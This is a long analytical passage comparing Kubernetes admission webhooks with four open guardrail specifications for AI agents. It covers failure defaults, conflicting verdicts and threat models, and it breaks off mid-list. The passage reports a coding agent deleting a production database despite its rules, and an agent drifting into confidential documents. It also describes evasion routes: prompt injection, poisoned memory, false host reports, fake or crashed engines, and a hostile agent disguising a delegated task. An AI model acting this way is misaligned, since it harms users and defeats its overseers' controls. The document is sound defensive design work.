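PodSecurityPolicy had clear flaws, but it wasn't locked in. Operators had good alternatives and could move one cluster at a time. Those with complicated rules could switch to outside products such as Gatekeeper or Kyverno, which connect to Kubernetes through admission webhooks.

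### A request passes through the webhooks

An admission webhook is a web service that checks proposed changes to a cluster. The API server, which receives every request to create, change or delete something, sends the proposal to the webhook and waits for a decision. Webhooks entered beta in version 1.9 in December 2017. Creating a pod involves these steps:

1. The API server checks the user's identity and permission to create pods.
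2. It calls each matching mutating webhook in turn. The message contains the operation, the user and the proposed pod. The webhook can reject the pod, accept it or return a list of changes.
3. The API server applies the changes and checks that the pod's description is still valid.
4. It sends the resulting version to all the matching validating webhooks at once. They can accept or reject the pod but not alter it.
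5. If all of them accept, the API server stores the pod's description, and Kubernetes starts the containers.

Running validation last solves a problem with mutating webhooks, whose order can vary. Suppose one webhook sets a rule for downloading software on every container in a pod, and a second then adds a logging container. The new container lacks the rule because the first webhook has already run. Kubernetes' *KEP-492* (2019), the plan for the stable version of webhooks, let a mutating webhook ask to run again after later changes. But the API server does not guarantee further runs if the second pass changes something else. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* therefore recommends a validating check for anything that must be true of the final pod.

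Kubernetes often offers the same kind of object under several version names. Originally, a webhook registered for one name also missed requests made under another, so a user could avoid a check by submitting the same object under a different name. In the stable version of the webhook API, Kubernetes by default converts equivalent requests to the form the webhook expects and sends them to it. Guardrails may face a similar problem if an agent can delete a file with either a dedicated tool or a shell command, but it would be much harder for a host to recognise that the two are equivalent.

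### When a check stops the cluster

Each webhook's configuration includes a timeout of 1 to 30 seconds and a failure policy. After an error or timeout, the "Ignore" policy lets the request through (fails open) and the "Fail" policy rejects it (fails closed), according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*.

Under "Fail", the cluster's reliability depends on the webhook's. If five independent webhooks check every request and each works 99.9% of the time, all five work 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% of the time, so the cluster would reject valid changes for about seven minutes a day on average. In practice, webhooks often fail together because they run on the same servers.

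Many webhooks run inside the cluster they check, which creates a circular dependency. One outage that Noble describes involved Kyverno, which had two copies running so that one could fail safely:

1. Both copies happened to be in the same part of the data centre, and that part failed.
2. Kubernetes tried to start two replacements.
3. The API server had to ask Kyverno to approve the new pods.
4. Kyverno wasn't running, so the API server rejected them.

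Kyverno could not restart, and the cluster could not accept other changes that needed Kyverno's approval. In another case, a test cluster shut down its worker servers every night to save money. This worked for weeks until someone installed an application with a fail-closed webhook. The next morning, Kubernetes could not create the pod meant to restart everything, because the webhook had shut down with the other applications.

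Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes a failure that spread further. Jetstack, a company that builds Kubernetes systems for customers, was upgrading a development cluster on Google's cloud. A new API server had to update a configuration record during startup, but a policy webhook didn't respond and the update timed out. The API server failed its health check and kept restarting. Servers across the cluster then had trouble reporting their status, so an automatic repair system treated them as broken and repeatedly destroyed and recreated them. Engineers recovered the cluster by deleting the webhook's configuration.

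The policy behind the Jetstack webhook covered only two kinds of object, and neither was the record that caused the outage. The engineers had registered the webhook too broadly, and they later limited it to those two kinds and to the parts of the cluster where development teams worked. Similar outages still happen. *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again* (Zwindler, 2026) reports one from a routine upgrade, which wasn't the author's first Kyverno incident of the year. These accounts can't show how common such failures are, since people write about outages more often than about uneventful upgrades. Google Cloud, which monitors many customers' clusters, also warns that badly configured webhooks can block essential system components.

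### Exemptions and how to evade them

Kubernetes' main advice for preventing these outages is to exempt essential components from checking. Administrators can exempt whole sections of a cluster, particular kinds of object, or requests that match a written condition. They can also give trusted staff an emergency exemption.

It is hard to know what to exempt. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* gives the example of ConfigMaps, which normally hold application settings. Some Kubernetes components also use them to decide which copy of a program is in charge, so a webhook that blocks changes to ConfigMaps might stop the cluster from recovering.

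Exemptions also give attackers a way around the check. KEP-492 warned that if an exemption depends on labels users attach to their own objects, they could avoid a webhook by choosing the right label. It advised using this method only for optional checks. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of an application run, has a similar setting. Its *Admission Webhooks* documentation describes an annotation, a note attached to an object, that turns off one of KEDA's safety checks.

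The API server never sends changes to webhook configurations through webhooks. If it did, a faulty webhook could block its own removal, and the Jetstack engineers might not have been able to delete theirs. But the same exemption lets an attacker with enough permissions turn off the check by deleting the configuration.

Developers proposed a solution in April 2020 but later dropped it, according to Noble. An experimental version arrived in Kubernetes 1.36 in 2026. *Admission Policies That Can't Be Deleted* (Kubernetes, 2026) explains that administrators can now store policies as files on the API server's disk. The server loads these files before it accepts any requests, which closes a gap at startup when other policies might not be active yet. Because administrators can repair a faulty file without going through the API server, these policies can safely protect webhook configurations from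 deletion.

With the new feature, the API server refuses to start if a policy file is invalid. If an administrator introduces an error while the server is running, the server keeps the last valid policy and records the problem, so it can preserve protection without an outage.

### From Ignore to Fail

The beta version of webhooks, called v1beta1, failed open unless the configuration specified otherwise. KEP-492's draft of the stable version, v1, still had "Ignore" as the default in the text last updated in May 2019. By the time v1 arrived in Kubernetes 1.16, the default was "Fail". Kubernetes (2019) had scheduled that release for September. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* and Google Cloud's *Kubernetes 1.22 deprecated APIs* record this change and two others:

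| Setting | Default in v1beta1 | Default in v1 |
|---|---|---|
| When the webhook fails | Ignore, so the request continues | Fail, so the API server rejects it |
| Equivalent requests under another version name | Not sent to the webhook | Converted and sent |
| Timeout | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

The shorter timeout makes failing closed slightly easier to tolerate, because a stuck webhook delays each request for less time. But a slow webhook also counts as failed sooner.

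The project could reverse the default without suddenly changing every cluster because v1beta1 and v1 worked side by side for almost two years. A configuration written for v1beta1 kept the old default until someone converted it to v1. Kubernetes 1.22 stopped accepting v1beta1 in August 2021. Kubernetes (2021) advised operators to turn off the old API versions before upgrading, as a test they could undo if something broke.

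The new default did not make every webhook fail closed. Kubernetes stores the failure policy with each configuration, so webhooks that had received "Ignore" under v1beta1 kept it after the upgrade. Products can also set their own policy, and the documentation for Gatekeeper 3.17 and KEDA 2.14, both released years after the change, still gives "Ignore" as the default. Gatekeeper relies on a separate audit to find objects that got through while its webhook was down.

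This may be sensible for a cluster, where an administrator can later find and delete a badly configured pod, though an attacker may already have used it. An administrator who audits an agent can find that it emailed a confidential file, but can't undo the disclosure.

Kubernetes recommends different failure policies for mutation and validation. A mutating webhook can fail open if a validating check then confirms that the result is acceptable. For example, if a webhook that adds a required security setting is down, a pod that already has the setting can still go through, while the validating check rejects one that lacks it. The validating check must be reliable, which is one reason to run it inside the API server.

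### Simple rules move into the server

Many webhooks enforce rules that fit in a few lines, such as a ban on containers with full access to the server. Running a separate web service for such a rule adds a network connection, a security certificate and another program that can fail. Kubernetes (2022) introduced an alternative in version 1.26, in which administrators write rules in Common Expression Language (CEL) and the API server evaluates them itself. Kubernetes (2024) announced in April that these validation rules had become stable in version 1.30. According to Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* documentation, rules that alter objects became stable in version 1.36.

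Built-in rules prevent the Kyverno deadlock because they don't need a separate pod to make the decision. Kubernetes' *KEP-3962* notes that the API server can also work out which fields a rule reads and changes, and use this to find an order that needs fewer repeated checks. Built-in rules are fast enough to run again after other changes. A rule can still fail while the server evaluates it, so it needs a failure policy too.

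Webhooks remain useful for decisions that require outside information or complicated logic, such as looking up a software package in a company's database. Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* aims to replace them for the vast majority of validation rules. The Kubernetes project now recommends built-in rules wherever they are sufficient. Those rules became stable more than six years after the first beta of webhooks, and by then operators had built many of their controls around separate services.

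### Kubernetes as a model for MCP

The designers of the Model Context Protocol's interceptors modeled them directly on Kubernetes. The original draft had three types of interceptor, for validating, altering and only observing messages. Degiorgio (2026), in *Updated SEP*, proposed removing the observing type and adding an audit mode to the other two. A lead of the group, who posts as PederHP, preferred to keep the observing type because the original design "mirrors kubernetes interceptors".

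The proposed version is arguably closer to Kubernetes, which has two kinds of admission webhook and handles audit records separately. It also includes the audit mode that PodSecurityPolicy lacked. Degiorgio argued that an operator could see what an interceptor would block, then change one field to start blocking it. Interceptors fail closed by default, as Kubernetes webhooks have since 2019.

Two assumptions behind the Kubernetes design may not hold for agents. The first is that a request contains the information needed to judge it. A pod's description usually does, but the email about the £40,000 renewal limit looks the same whether the user or an attacker supplied the figure. The second is that the API server reports requests to webhooks accurately. This is reasonable in Kubernetes because an attacker who controls the API server already controls the cluster and has little need to deceive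 a webhook. But an agent's host may run on an employee's laptop while the company runs the guardrail elsewhere, so an attacker who compromises the host could gain a great deal by sending the guardrail false reports.

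## How do today's open guardrail specifications work, and which threats do they assume?

Four open specifications describe in detail how a guardrail should check an agent's actions. Work on MCP interceptors began at Bloomberg in November 2025, AARM and AARTS date from February 2026, and Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification in June. The four differ in what information the guardrail receives and what should happen when it fails. Their threat models are more similar. They assume that an outsider misleads the agent, and most assume that the software running the agent still accurately reports what the agent is about to do.

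### Validators and mutators in MCP

Sambhav Kothari of Bloomberg wrote the first interceptor proposal, SEP-1763. The Model Context Protocol project chartered a working group on 21 April 2026, and three of the group's five leads work at Bloomberg. According to MCP Hangar, a revised proposal, SEP-2624, replaced the original. At the end of November, neither proposal was on the project's list of accepted and final proposals.

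An interceptor registers for the operations it should inspect, such as tool calls, reading data from a server, and server requests for text from the model or information from the user. It can check the request, the response, or both. A validator passes or fails a message, while a mutator returns an altered version, for example with a customer's name removed. Validators run in parallel because they don't change the message, while mutators run in sequence because each works on the previous one's output.

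Whether mutators or validators run first depends on which way a message crosses a trust boundary, the line between systems that different parties control. Mutators run first on outgoing messages, so that validators check the version that will be sent. Incoming messages are validated first, so that nothing transforms a message before a check has accepted it. Kubernetes, by contrast, always validates last.

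An earlier draft had a protocol command that ran a chain of interceptors. Degiorgio removed it in April and made chaining a convenience feature of software libraries. The client's code now finds the available interceptors, sorts them, calls each one and combines the results. The interceptors therefore run in the specified order only if that code follows it.

Each interceptor has a "failOpen" setting, which defaults to false, and the caller can set a time limit for each call. Degiorgio's example of an exception is an audit logger, which runs in audit mode with failOpen set to true because a missing log entry is usually a poor reason to stop work.

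Bloomberg's reasons come from finance. Agentic AI Foundation's *Building Trust Into the Protocol* summarises a talk by Ania Musial, who heads the company's AI platform products. She listed the disclosure of non-public information, unauthorised financial advice, market manipulation, and misleading or invented financial narratives as risks to control. An agent can give unauthorised advice without any attacker. Musial wants compliance rules to apply consistently whenever data moves between tools. A fail-closed default suits a business in which one unchecked message can break a regulation.

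### AARTS and the separate security engine

Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, dated its AARTS draft 24 February 2026 and announced it on 5 March. In the draft, the host reports events and enforces verdicts, a small adapter translates the host's events into the common format, and a security engine decides the verdicts. The engine can run inside the host's process, as a separate program on the same machine, or as a remote service. Before the first event, the host and the engine check that they support the same major version. If they don't, the host sends that engine no events.

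AARTS requires the host to wait for a verdict at 13 of the 20 interception points. At five others, the host may continue with a warning if the engine takes too long. The host only notifies the engine at the remaining two, which occur when a session ends and after a user answers a question from the guardrail.

Hosts can adopt the draft in stages:

| Level | Interception points | Tools the host must cover | Main additions |
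|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | Shell commands, writing and editing files, web requests, MCP calls, package installation | Session start and the check before a tool runs |
| Standard | 8 | Every category in the AARTS list | Plug-ins, the full prompt, tool results, questions to the user |
| Comprehensive | 20 | Every category in the AARTS list | Memory, sub-agents, condensed conversations, final output |

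The host must pass data to the engine exactly as the agent expressed it. The engine decodes hidden text and works out which file a path refers to. If a user chooses "always allow", the host forwards the choice and the engine decides what it covers. The stated aim is to keep hosts simple and avoid small differences between them.

This arrangement also puts nearly all the security judgement into the kind of product Gen Digital makes. Křoustek, the company's director of threat research, openly traces the draft to problems his team met while building its own engine. The verdict format resembles an antivirus report, with a threat category, a severity and a detection method, such as a pattern match or a reputation check. A specialist may well detect attacks better than a host developer, but a host that follows AARTS has little protection of its own if the engine is missing.

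### Microsoft's manifest and snapshot

Microsoft supplies working software with its specification. The operator writes a manifest, a file that lists the policies, the points at which they apply, the agent's tools and any outside classifiers. At each of the eight points, the host submits a snapshot of the session. The runtime adds the classifiers' results and the tool's security labels, evaluates the policy and returns a verdict for the host to carry out. Policies can use Rego or Cedar, two existing policy languages.

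The runtime keeps no state between calls. Given the same manifest, snapshot and classifier results, it returns the same verdict, which makes decisions easy to reproduce after an incident and policies portable. Test cases check that the .NET and Rust versions reach identical verdicts on the same snapshots. The drawback is that the runtime depends on the host to supply a complete snapshot.

The format has already changed. Microsoft's launch post lists four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate) and treats redaction as a separate effect. Microsoft's later documentation lists five, because the version in its Agent Governance Toolkit treats redaction and other alterations as a "transform" verdict. Few policies had to change at that stage.

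In its launch post, Microsoft says it started the project because customers were combining classifiers, validations and custom checks in their own code. Each framework had its own extension points, so a security team had no single place to write or audit its rules. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a Slack access token to post a meeting summary, but the same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control cannot express that difference. These are the priorities of a company that supplies large organisations with central security teams. The software can directly guard Microsoft's own agent framework, but the same manifest also works with competing frameworks.

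### AARM as a product category

AARM sets out what a product must do to count as runtime security for agents. Herman Errico released it in early February 2026. The name came from technical product research at Vanta, a compliance software company, according to *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026). Vanta donated the specification in April, and Errico now co-chairs the Alliance's working group. AARM's stated purpose is to give buyers a common vocabulary and vendors a shared target before each company invents its own.

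Version 1.0, Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management*, has six mandatory requirements. A conforming system must:

1. intercept every action before it runs;
2. keep a record of the agent's task and its earlier actions in the session;
3. judge each action against both the policy and that task;
4. be able to allow, deny or modify an action, send it to a person for approval, or defer it;
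5. produce a record of each decision that reveals later tampering;
6. tie each record cryptographically to a particular agent.

Three further requirements are recommendations: measuring how far the agent has drifted from its task, exporting records in a standard format, and limiting credentials to what each action needs.

Deferral, the unusual verdict, lets the system hold an action until it has more information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, the accompanying paper, gives the example of an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the normal maintenance period. The change may be legitimate, but nothing in the session explains it.

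The specification lists eleven threats. Many involve hostile content or manipulation: prompt injection, malicious tool output, poisoned memory, a tampered environment, hijacked goals, the confused deputy, and instructions that spread between agents. The others are data exfiltration, excessive credentials, leaks through side channels, and "intent drift", in which an agent gradually strays from its task. Version 1.0 requires a conforming system to address all eleven. But the paper describes the protection against side channels, tampered environments, and instructions that spread between agents as partial, so conformance doesn't prove that a product stops every threat on the list.

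The conformance rules show the connection to Vanta's business most clearly. The working group reviews evidence from the vendor, and the vendor must also have paying customers in production and a recognised security certification such as SOC 2 Type II. Vanta sells software that helps companies manage such certifications. The emphasis on evidence fits this business, though investigators would also want tamper-evident records after an incident.

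The Cloud Security Alliance's draft *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, open for comment until July 2026, makes AARM the runtime enforcement part of a ten-layer framework. Errico's text announces a version 2.0 with requirements for several agents working together.

### Hooks that came before the standards

Coding agents had interception points before a common format for them existed. Resilient Cyber names Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw as products that have all added hooks. Bloomberg (2026) cites Claude Code's hooks and products from OpenAI and Amazon as evidence of demand for interceptors.

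Claude Code has influenced the vocabulary too. AARTS uses several of the same event names, including SessionStart, PreToolUse, PostToolUse and PreCompact. The shared names make adapters easier to write, but they also commit a general standard to one product's way of dividing up the agent's loop. The MCP group leaves such host internals out of scope and standardises only the interface.

Other projects address parts of the same problem. The open-source proxy agentgateway can send prompts and model responses to an outside service, which passes, masks or rejects them. The proxy sits on the network path, so the agent's code doesn't need to change. The separate Agent Control Standard also aims to govern agents at runtime.

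### One email under each specification

Suppose an agent tries to send a vendor the email from the earlier example, "Our limit for the renewal is £40,000." The company wants to keep confidential figures internal unless an employee has decided to share them.

Under the MCP proposal, the email tool would normally sit on an MCP server. Before sending a tool-call request, the client calls the validator registered for such requests. The validator receives the tool's name and arguments, including the recipient and the text. In the Go reference implementation, a short function reads this data and returns a result marked valid or invalid. The validator can only pass or fail the call, so any request for human approval has to happen elsewhere. A mutator could instead remove the figure before validation. If the validator times out, the client should block the email, because failOpen is false by default.

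An AARTS host would send a PreToolUse event. The standard tool list has no category for email, so the call arrives either as an MCP call or as "other" with the host's own name for the tool. AARTS also has no artifact type for an email address, so the engine has to find the recipient in the tool's input. The event can include provenance, which in AARTS covers whether another program altered the user's request, which skill is active and whether a sub-agent is acting. It doesn't show that the vendor's document led to the email.

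At the Standard level, the engine also receives tool results and the full prompt. If it keeps a record of earlier events, it may be able to match the £40,000 to the negotiating file and check whether the user typed the sentence. The engine can then allow the email, deny it as data exfiltration or have the host ask the user. If the host has no way to ask, it must block the email. But if the engine doesn't answer within the time limit (AARTS recommends five seconds), the host by default logs the failure and sends the email.

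A Basic host might not report the email, because the Basic level requires it to cover MCP calls but not tools in the "other" category. If the email function is built into the host, the host can send the message without consulting the engine and still meet the Basic requirements.

In a similar example from Microsoft's launch post, the manifest gives the "send_email" tool an "internal" clearance, and a short policy denies any email to a recipient outside the company. The policy receives the tool's arguments, the snapshot, any classifier results and the tool's labels. Python and Node.js hosts load the same manifest, and both block such an email.

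That simple policy would also block the email when the user typed the figure and wanted to share it. To distinguish the two cases, the host has to label the negotiating file and the vendor's document and track whether either one influenced the message. With those labels in the snapshot, a policy could allow the user's own sentence and deny the leaked one. It could also remove the figure or send the email to a person for approval. Runtime errors become denials, so a classifier that times out should stop the email. An approval request also fails closed if nobody has set up an approval service.

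AARM would require any product in this position to compare the email with the user's original request. In the AARM paper's example, an employee asks an agent to summarise sales for the company's leadership, and the agent reads customer records and then emails an outside partner. Reading the records and sending email are both permitted, but the paper's sample policy denies outside email once the session has touched personal data, so a product that receives only the email cannot apply the policy.

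### The six design choices compared

| Design choice | MCP interceptors | AARTS 0.1 | Microsoft's specification | AARM 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is trusted | The client or server that calls the interceptors | The host, to report events and enforce verdicts | The host, to supply the snapshot and enforce verdicts | The AARM system and its infrastructure, but not the agent framework |
| What data passes | The message, with configuration and context | The event, the tool's input and some provenance | The snapshot, classifier results and tool labels | The action, identities, original request and session history |
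| When the check runs | Before or after MCP operations, with room for custom events | At 2, 8 or 20 points, depending on the level | At eight points | Before every action |
| Which verdicts exist | Pass or fail, or an altered message | Allow, deny, ask | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Allow, deny, modify, seek approval, defer |
| What happens on failure | Closed by default, open as an option | Open by default, closed as an option | Closed | Closed in the gateway design |
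| What conformance demands | Not settled in the draft | Coverage of points and tools by the host | The same verdict from each version of the software | Evidence for six or nine requirements, which the working group reviews |

The failure defaults partly reflect each group's intended first users. Křoustek was thinking of developer tools, where a stalled check interrupts a programmer, and Bloomberg and Microsoft of companies with rules to enforce. AARM's mandatory requirements don't include a separate failure default, but they forbid any action from bypassing the control system, which would be hard to reconcile with failing open.

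Conformance also means something different in each specification. An AARTS level describes how much a host reports, Microsoft's tests compare versions of its own software, and AARM assesses a security product. A company could conform to one without having any evidence that it conforms to the other two.

### The attacker they share

Prompt injection is the most common threat described in these texts. Microsoft won't rely on system prompts alone because an attacker's text can reach the model alongside them. Křoustek warns that injected text can steer an agent's use of tools. Errico's paper lists documents, emails, web pages and tool results as expected sources of injected text.

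Attacks can also come through malicious add-ons. AARTS defines checks before a host loads a plug-in or a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) and before it connects to an MCP server. The engine can have the host load a skill's instructions but discard any hooks it contains. Křoustek explains that this stops the add-on from disabling the security layer meant to govern it. AARTS also treats hook settings from a downloaded project as untrusted, since opening someone else's code shouldn't silently change the guardrail.

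Three of the four rely on an honest host. An AARTS engine receives only what the host sends, a Microsoft policy can evaluate only what the host puts in the snapshot, and in the MCP proposal the client may decide which interceptors to call. If attackers take over that software, they can leave out the dangerous action or ignore a denial. Chris McHenry of Aviatrix, which tested Microsoft's specification privately, argues on Microsoft's page that a standard is only as strong as the layer that enforces it. He wants enforcement in the network, which the agent doesn't control. Aviatrix sells a network firewall, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a separate enforcement layer would still help if a host were compromised.

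AARM is the exception because it treats the agent framework as untrusted. How far this helps depends on where the operator installs the check:

| AARM architecture | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on the tool protocol | Agent code cannot bypass it if all tool traffic must pass through | It misses shell commands and direct connections, and may not know the user's request |
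| Code inside the agent framework | It has the fullest view of the task | It relies on the framework and can miss actions on other paths |
| Monitor in the operating system's kernel | It is the hardest to bypass | It sees system calls but not what they mean for the task |
| Hooks from the agent's vendor | It needs little work from the customer | It depends on the vendor's coverage and quality |

The second and fourth designs require an operator to trust software that is untrusted under AARM's threat model. The first and third require less of that trust but usually provide less information for judging an action. Errico therefore recommends combining several designs. The kernel monitor cannot meet the requirements alone because it cannot determine whether an action fits the user's request.

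All four also concentrate on the moment before a tool runs. AARTS calls this the primary enforcement point, and Křoustek expects it to catch most real threats. The AARM paper argues that a tool call is concrete enough to inspect, whereas nobody can reliably read the model's intentions from its reasoning. Microsoft and AARM can use the session's history, but each decision still concerns one action. This suits the £40,000 email, where a single step does the damage, but works less well when harm builds up over many individually acceptable steps, as in the workflows that Chen and colleagues tested.

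### Memory, sub-agents and the flow of data

The specifications differ more over what happens around the tool call. The AARM paper describes an attacker who plants a false preference in an agent's long-term memory, telling it to copy an outside address on every email that contains financial data. The agent then follows the instruction in later sessions without any new attack. AARTS has separate checks before an agent writes to memory and before it uses what it retrieves, although only Comprehensive hosts must provide them. Microsoft's eight points don't include memory, so a policy would apply to the write only if the agent made it through a tool. AARM lists poisoned memory among its threats but leaves the security of the storage to other controls.

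AARTS also covers the loss of security information when the host condenses a long conversation. The summary may omit a warning or an earlier denial, and the agent could then retry the blocked email. A Comprehensive host must let the engine inspect the summary. The engine can reject it or add the lost information back.

Agents can also hand work to sub-agents. Under AARTS, the engine can approve a new sub-agent but limit it to certain tools. If the engine permits only reading files and fetching web pages and the sub-agent tries to send an email, the host must refuse without asking the engine again. The AARM paper proposes carrying the original request from agent to agent, so that the last one can still compare an action with what the user wanted. It adds that full protection needs shared tracing standards that researchers are still developing. Microsoft's list has no point for creating a sub-agent,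 and the MCP charter doesn't include sub-agent creation among its named operations, though hosts can define custom events.

Microsoft's specification does the most to track the flow of data. The host labels information by source, the manifest labels each tool with a clearance, and a policy can compare the two. AARM tracks the sensitivity of the data an agent has read, which supports rules such as "no outside email after reading personal data". Such a rule is cruder than tracking influence, because it also blocks harmless emails unrelated to that data. In AARTS, the information sent to the engine can include where a plug-in came from and which programs changed a prompt, but the tool-call event has no field for the documents that influenced an argument.

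### A misled model or a hostile one?

AARM tells designers not to trust the model, but adds, "This does not mean models are adversarial—they are not." Its reason for distrust is that the model processes hostile material and nobody can verify its reasoning. AARM also excludes poisoned training data and altered model weights from its scope, leaving deliberately corrupted models to other defences.

AARM does account for agents that go wrong without an attacker. In its example of intent drift, a user asks for help preparing for a customer meeting. The agent finds a competitor mentioned in the customer's emails, searches for more about that competitor and eventually opens confidential strategy documents. Each step looks like thorough preparation. Microsoft similarly refers to tool misuse and unintended actions, and Bloomberg's list includes invented financial narratives.

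Agents also break rules without an outsider's help. Resilient Cyber describes a coding agent at PocketOS that deleted a production database in nine seconds, although it could list the safety rules it had broken. A guardrail that blocks database deletion would have helped whatever the cause.

These cases involve error or excessive zeal and don't require a model that knowingly evades the guardrail. Some checks would still work against such a model. A ban on outside recipients, for example, applies regardless of why the agent wrote the email. Other checks rely partly on the agent's own account of what it is doing. When an AARTS engine decides whether to approve a sub-agent, the event must include the delegated task, which the parent agent will often have written. A misled agent may describe the task accurately and reveal the attack, but a hostile agent would have a reason to make the task sound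 harmless.

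## What do the specifications leave unspecified, and who then decides?

Every specification leaves some decisions to its implementers, often for good reason. AARTS puts detection algorithms out of scope so that security companies can choose their own methods. This is a deliberate extension point, because the text names the decision and assigns it to them. When a specification simply omits a decision, the host's developers and the guardrail's developers can each assume that the other has handled it.

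AARTS also leaves out how to secure the connection to a remote security engine. It requires hosts that use one to secure the connection and refers them to section 10.1 for the details, but that section is about whether to trust configuration files from downloaded projects. A developer might reasonably encrypt the connection without verifying the engine's identity. An attacker who could redirect the traffic could then run a fake engine that allows everything.

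| Matter | What the text leaves open | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Payloads | The MCP draft no longer defines the data for each event | Host developers |
| Order of checks | MCP client libraries run the chain | Library authors |
| Conflicting verdicts | AARTS has two rules | Host developers, or users who change the setting |
| History | Microsoft and MCP don't require anyone to keep a full record | Host developers and operators |
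| Data labels | MCP makes descriptions of a tool's behaviour optional | Tool developers |
| Quality of detection | AARTS and Microsoft's tests don't measure it | Guardrail vendors and policy authors |
| After a denial | AARTS doesn't settle what the agent learns | Host developers |
| Identity | AARTS has no field for the responsible person | Operators |
| Privacy | AARTS sets no limit on how long an engine keeps data | Vendors and their customers |
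| Patents | AARTS postpones the question | Each patent holder |

### Payloads and the order of checks

The original MCP interceptor proposal defined the request and response data for every type of event. Degiorgio removed that section in April 2026. The removal may matter little for tool calls, because MCP already defines those messages. But WorkOS's description of the older draft also lists an event for requests to language models, modelled on a common chat format. If host developers choose their own formats for this event, an interceptor may look for planned tool calls in a field that a particular host doesn't use. It would find none and let the response through.

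Markus Eisele describes a similar problem with IBM's coding agent Bob in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026). He wanted to stop the agent from editing a configuration file, so he attached a check to the tool "write_file". The check never ran because the agent made its edits with "apply_diff". After he added the second tool, the check blocked a legitimate edit because the tool's arguments weren't in the field that the documentation named. He noticed the mistake immediately because his script blocked anything it couldn't read, whereas a script that allowed unreadable events would have appeared to work.

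AARTS would have helped with the first problem, since even Basic hosts must report both writing and editing files under standard names.

The order of checks can also affect the outcome. In the draft that WorkOS describes, each mutator has a priority number, and mutators with the same number run in alphabetical order. Suppose "pii-redactor" removes phone numbers from outgoing messages and "profile-lookup" adds the customer's contact details. If they have equal priority, the redactor runs first and the lookup then adds a phone number that nothing removes. If "profile-lookup" were called "contact-lookup" instead, the redactor would run last and remove the number. A validator might still catch the leak, but only if someone had installed one that checks for phone numbers. The draft suggests ranges of priority numbers for different jobs but doesn't enforce them.

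Implementers also disagree about when to intervene. Some want interceptors to hide dangerous tools from the model, so that a prompt injection can't make it call them. Others prefer to check each call, because a tool may be safe with some arguments and unsafe with others. The draft permits both, so whoever runs the interceptors decides.

### Three checkers and two rules

Suppose three checkers examine the email that reveals the £40,000 renewal limit. A malware scanner finds nothing and returns "allow". A prompt injection detector flags the vendor's document as suspicious and returns "ask". A data-leak checker matches the figure to one in the negotiating file and returns "deny".

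Under Section 6.6 of AARTS, the strictest decision wins, so the host blocks the email. Section 12 sets the default to "allow" unless every hook returns "deny", so the host sends it. Section 12 also offers majority voting, but here the vote is tied, and the text has no rule for ties.

The two sections can be reconciled if "evaluation signals" in section 6.6 means the results of several methods inside one engine, since section 12 covers separate hooks. But AARTS doesn't define an evaluation signal, and section 6.6 applies whenever several of them concern the same event. Even if this reading is correct, a company that buys the three checkers from three vendors leaks its limit, which it would have kept secret by buying them as one engine.

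Section 12 also allows hooks for logging, analytics and workflow automation, but doesn't specify whether a host should count their responses when deciding whether to block an action. If a host does count them, installing a logger that always returns "allow" alongside a company's only security engine prevents that engine from blocking anything.

Engine failures have a similar effect. Under the fail-open default, a crashed engine counts as "allow", so an attacker who can crash one of three engines can override denials from the other two. Switching to fail-closed may not help, because the crashed engine then counts as "deny" and the action can still proceed if another engine allows it. But Section 9.1 requires the host to block the action after such a failure, so the host's developer must decide which section to follow.

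The permissive default does have a purpose, which is to prevent a newly installed hook from unexpectedly stopping people's work. Suppose each of three checkers catches 90% of attacks and wrongly denies 2% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent:

| Denials needed to block | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 5.9% |
| Two | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| Three | 72.9% | Less than 0.001% |

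Requiring all three checkers to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it blocks fewer attacks than any one checker would alone. Real checkers often miss the same attacks, which would make the differences smaller.

The other specifications avoid this conflict. In the MCP draft that WorkOS describes, an error from any one validator stops the message. Microsoft's specification binds one policy to each interception point, according to Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, so the policy's author decides how to combine the classifiers' results.

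### Who keeps the history?

A policy in Microsoft's format can connect the email to the negotiating file only if the host includes earlier steps in the snapshot. The example in Microsoft's launch post includes only the call's identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, which is enough for a rule against all outside email. Suppose a policy denies outside email only if a label in the snapshot shows that the agent has read a confidential file. If the host never records what the agent reads, the label is missing and the policy allows the email. The fail-closed rule doesn't apply, because nothing has failed. A policy can return labels for the host to store with new data, but the toolkit's documentation describes storing them as something the host "can" do.

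The final version of MCP's new specification came out on 28 July 2026 and removed sessions (PPC Land, *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, 2026). This made it harder to connect one call with another. Previously, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client then had to send with every request. Without sessions, any copy of a server can handle any request, so companies can run MCP servers behind ordinary load balancers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

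The MCP 2026-07-28 release removed a standard way to tell which calls belonged together. It didn't abolish a guaranteed record, because servers had never been required to issue session identifiers or store anything about a client, as Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*. Without sessions, the maintainers could not safely limit a list of tasks to the right client, so they had to drop the command for listing tasks.

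A guardrail on the server side has the same problem. One copy of the server might handle the request to read the negotiating file, and another the request to send the email. The company has to supply its own identifier and a shared store to connect the two requests. The release standardises the names of tracing fields that could link the calls, but a guardrail can't rely on them unless every client fills them in consistently. AARTS requires a session identifier on every event but doesn't require the engine to keep a record of earlier events. Only AARM requires a record of earlier actions.

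Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, show how often the missing information matters. They wrote 45 rules for customer-service agents in retail, air travel and telecoms. Their system, LeanGuard, checked each proposed call against those rules, the current state of the company's database and a journal of earlier events. Across five models from the Qwen family, it stopped 1,702 calls:

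- 411 were missing an earlier step, mostly because the agent acted before identifying the customer or looking up the record.
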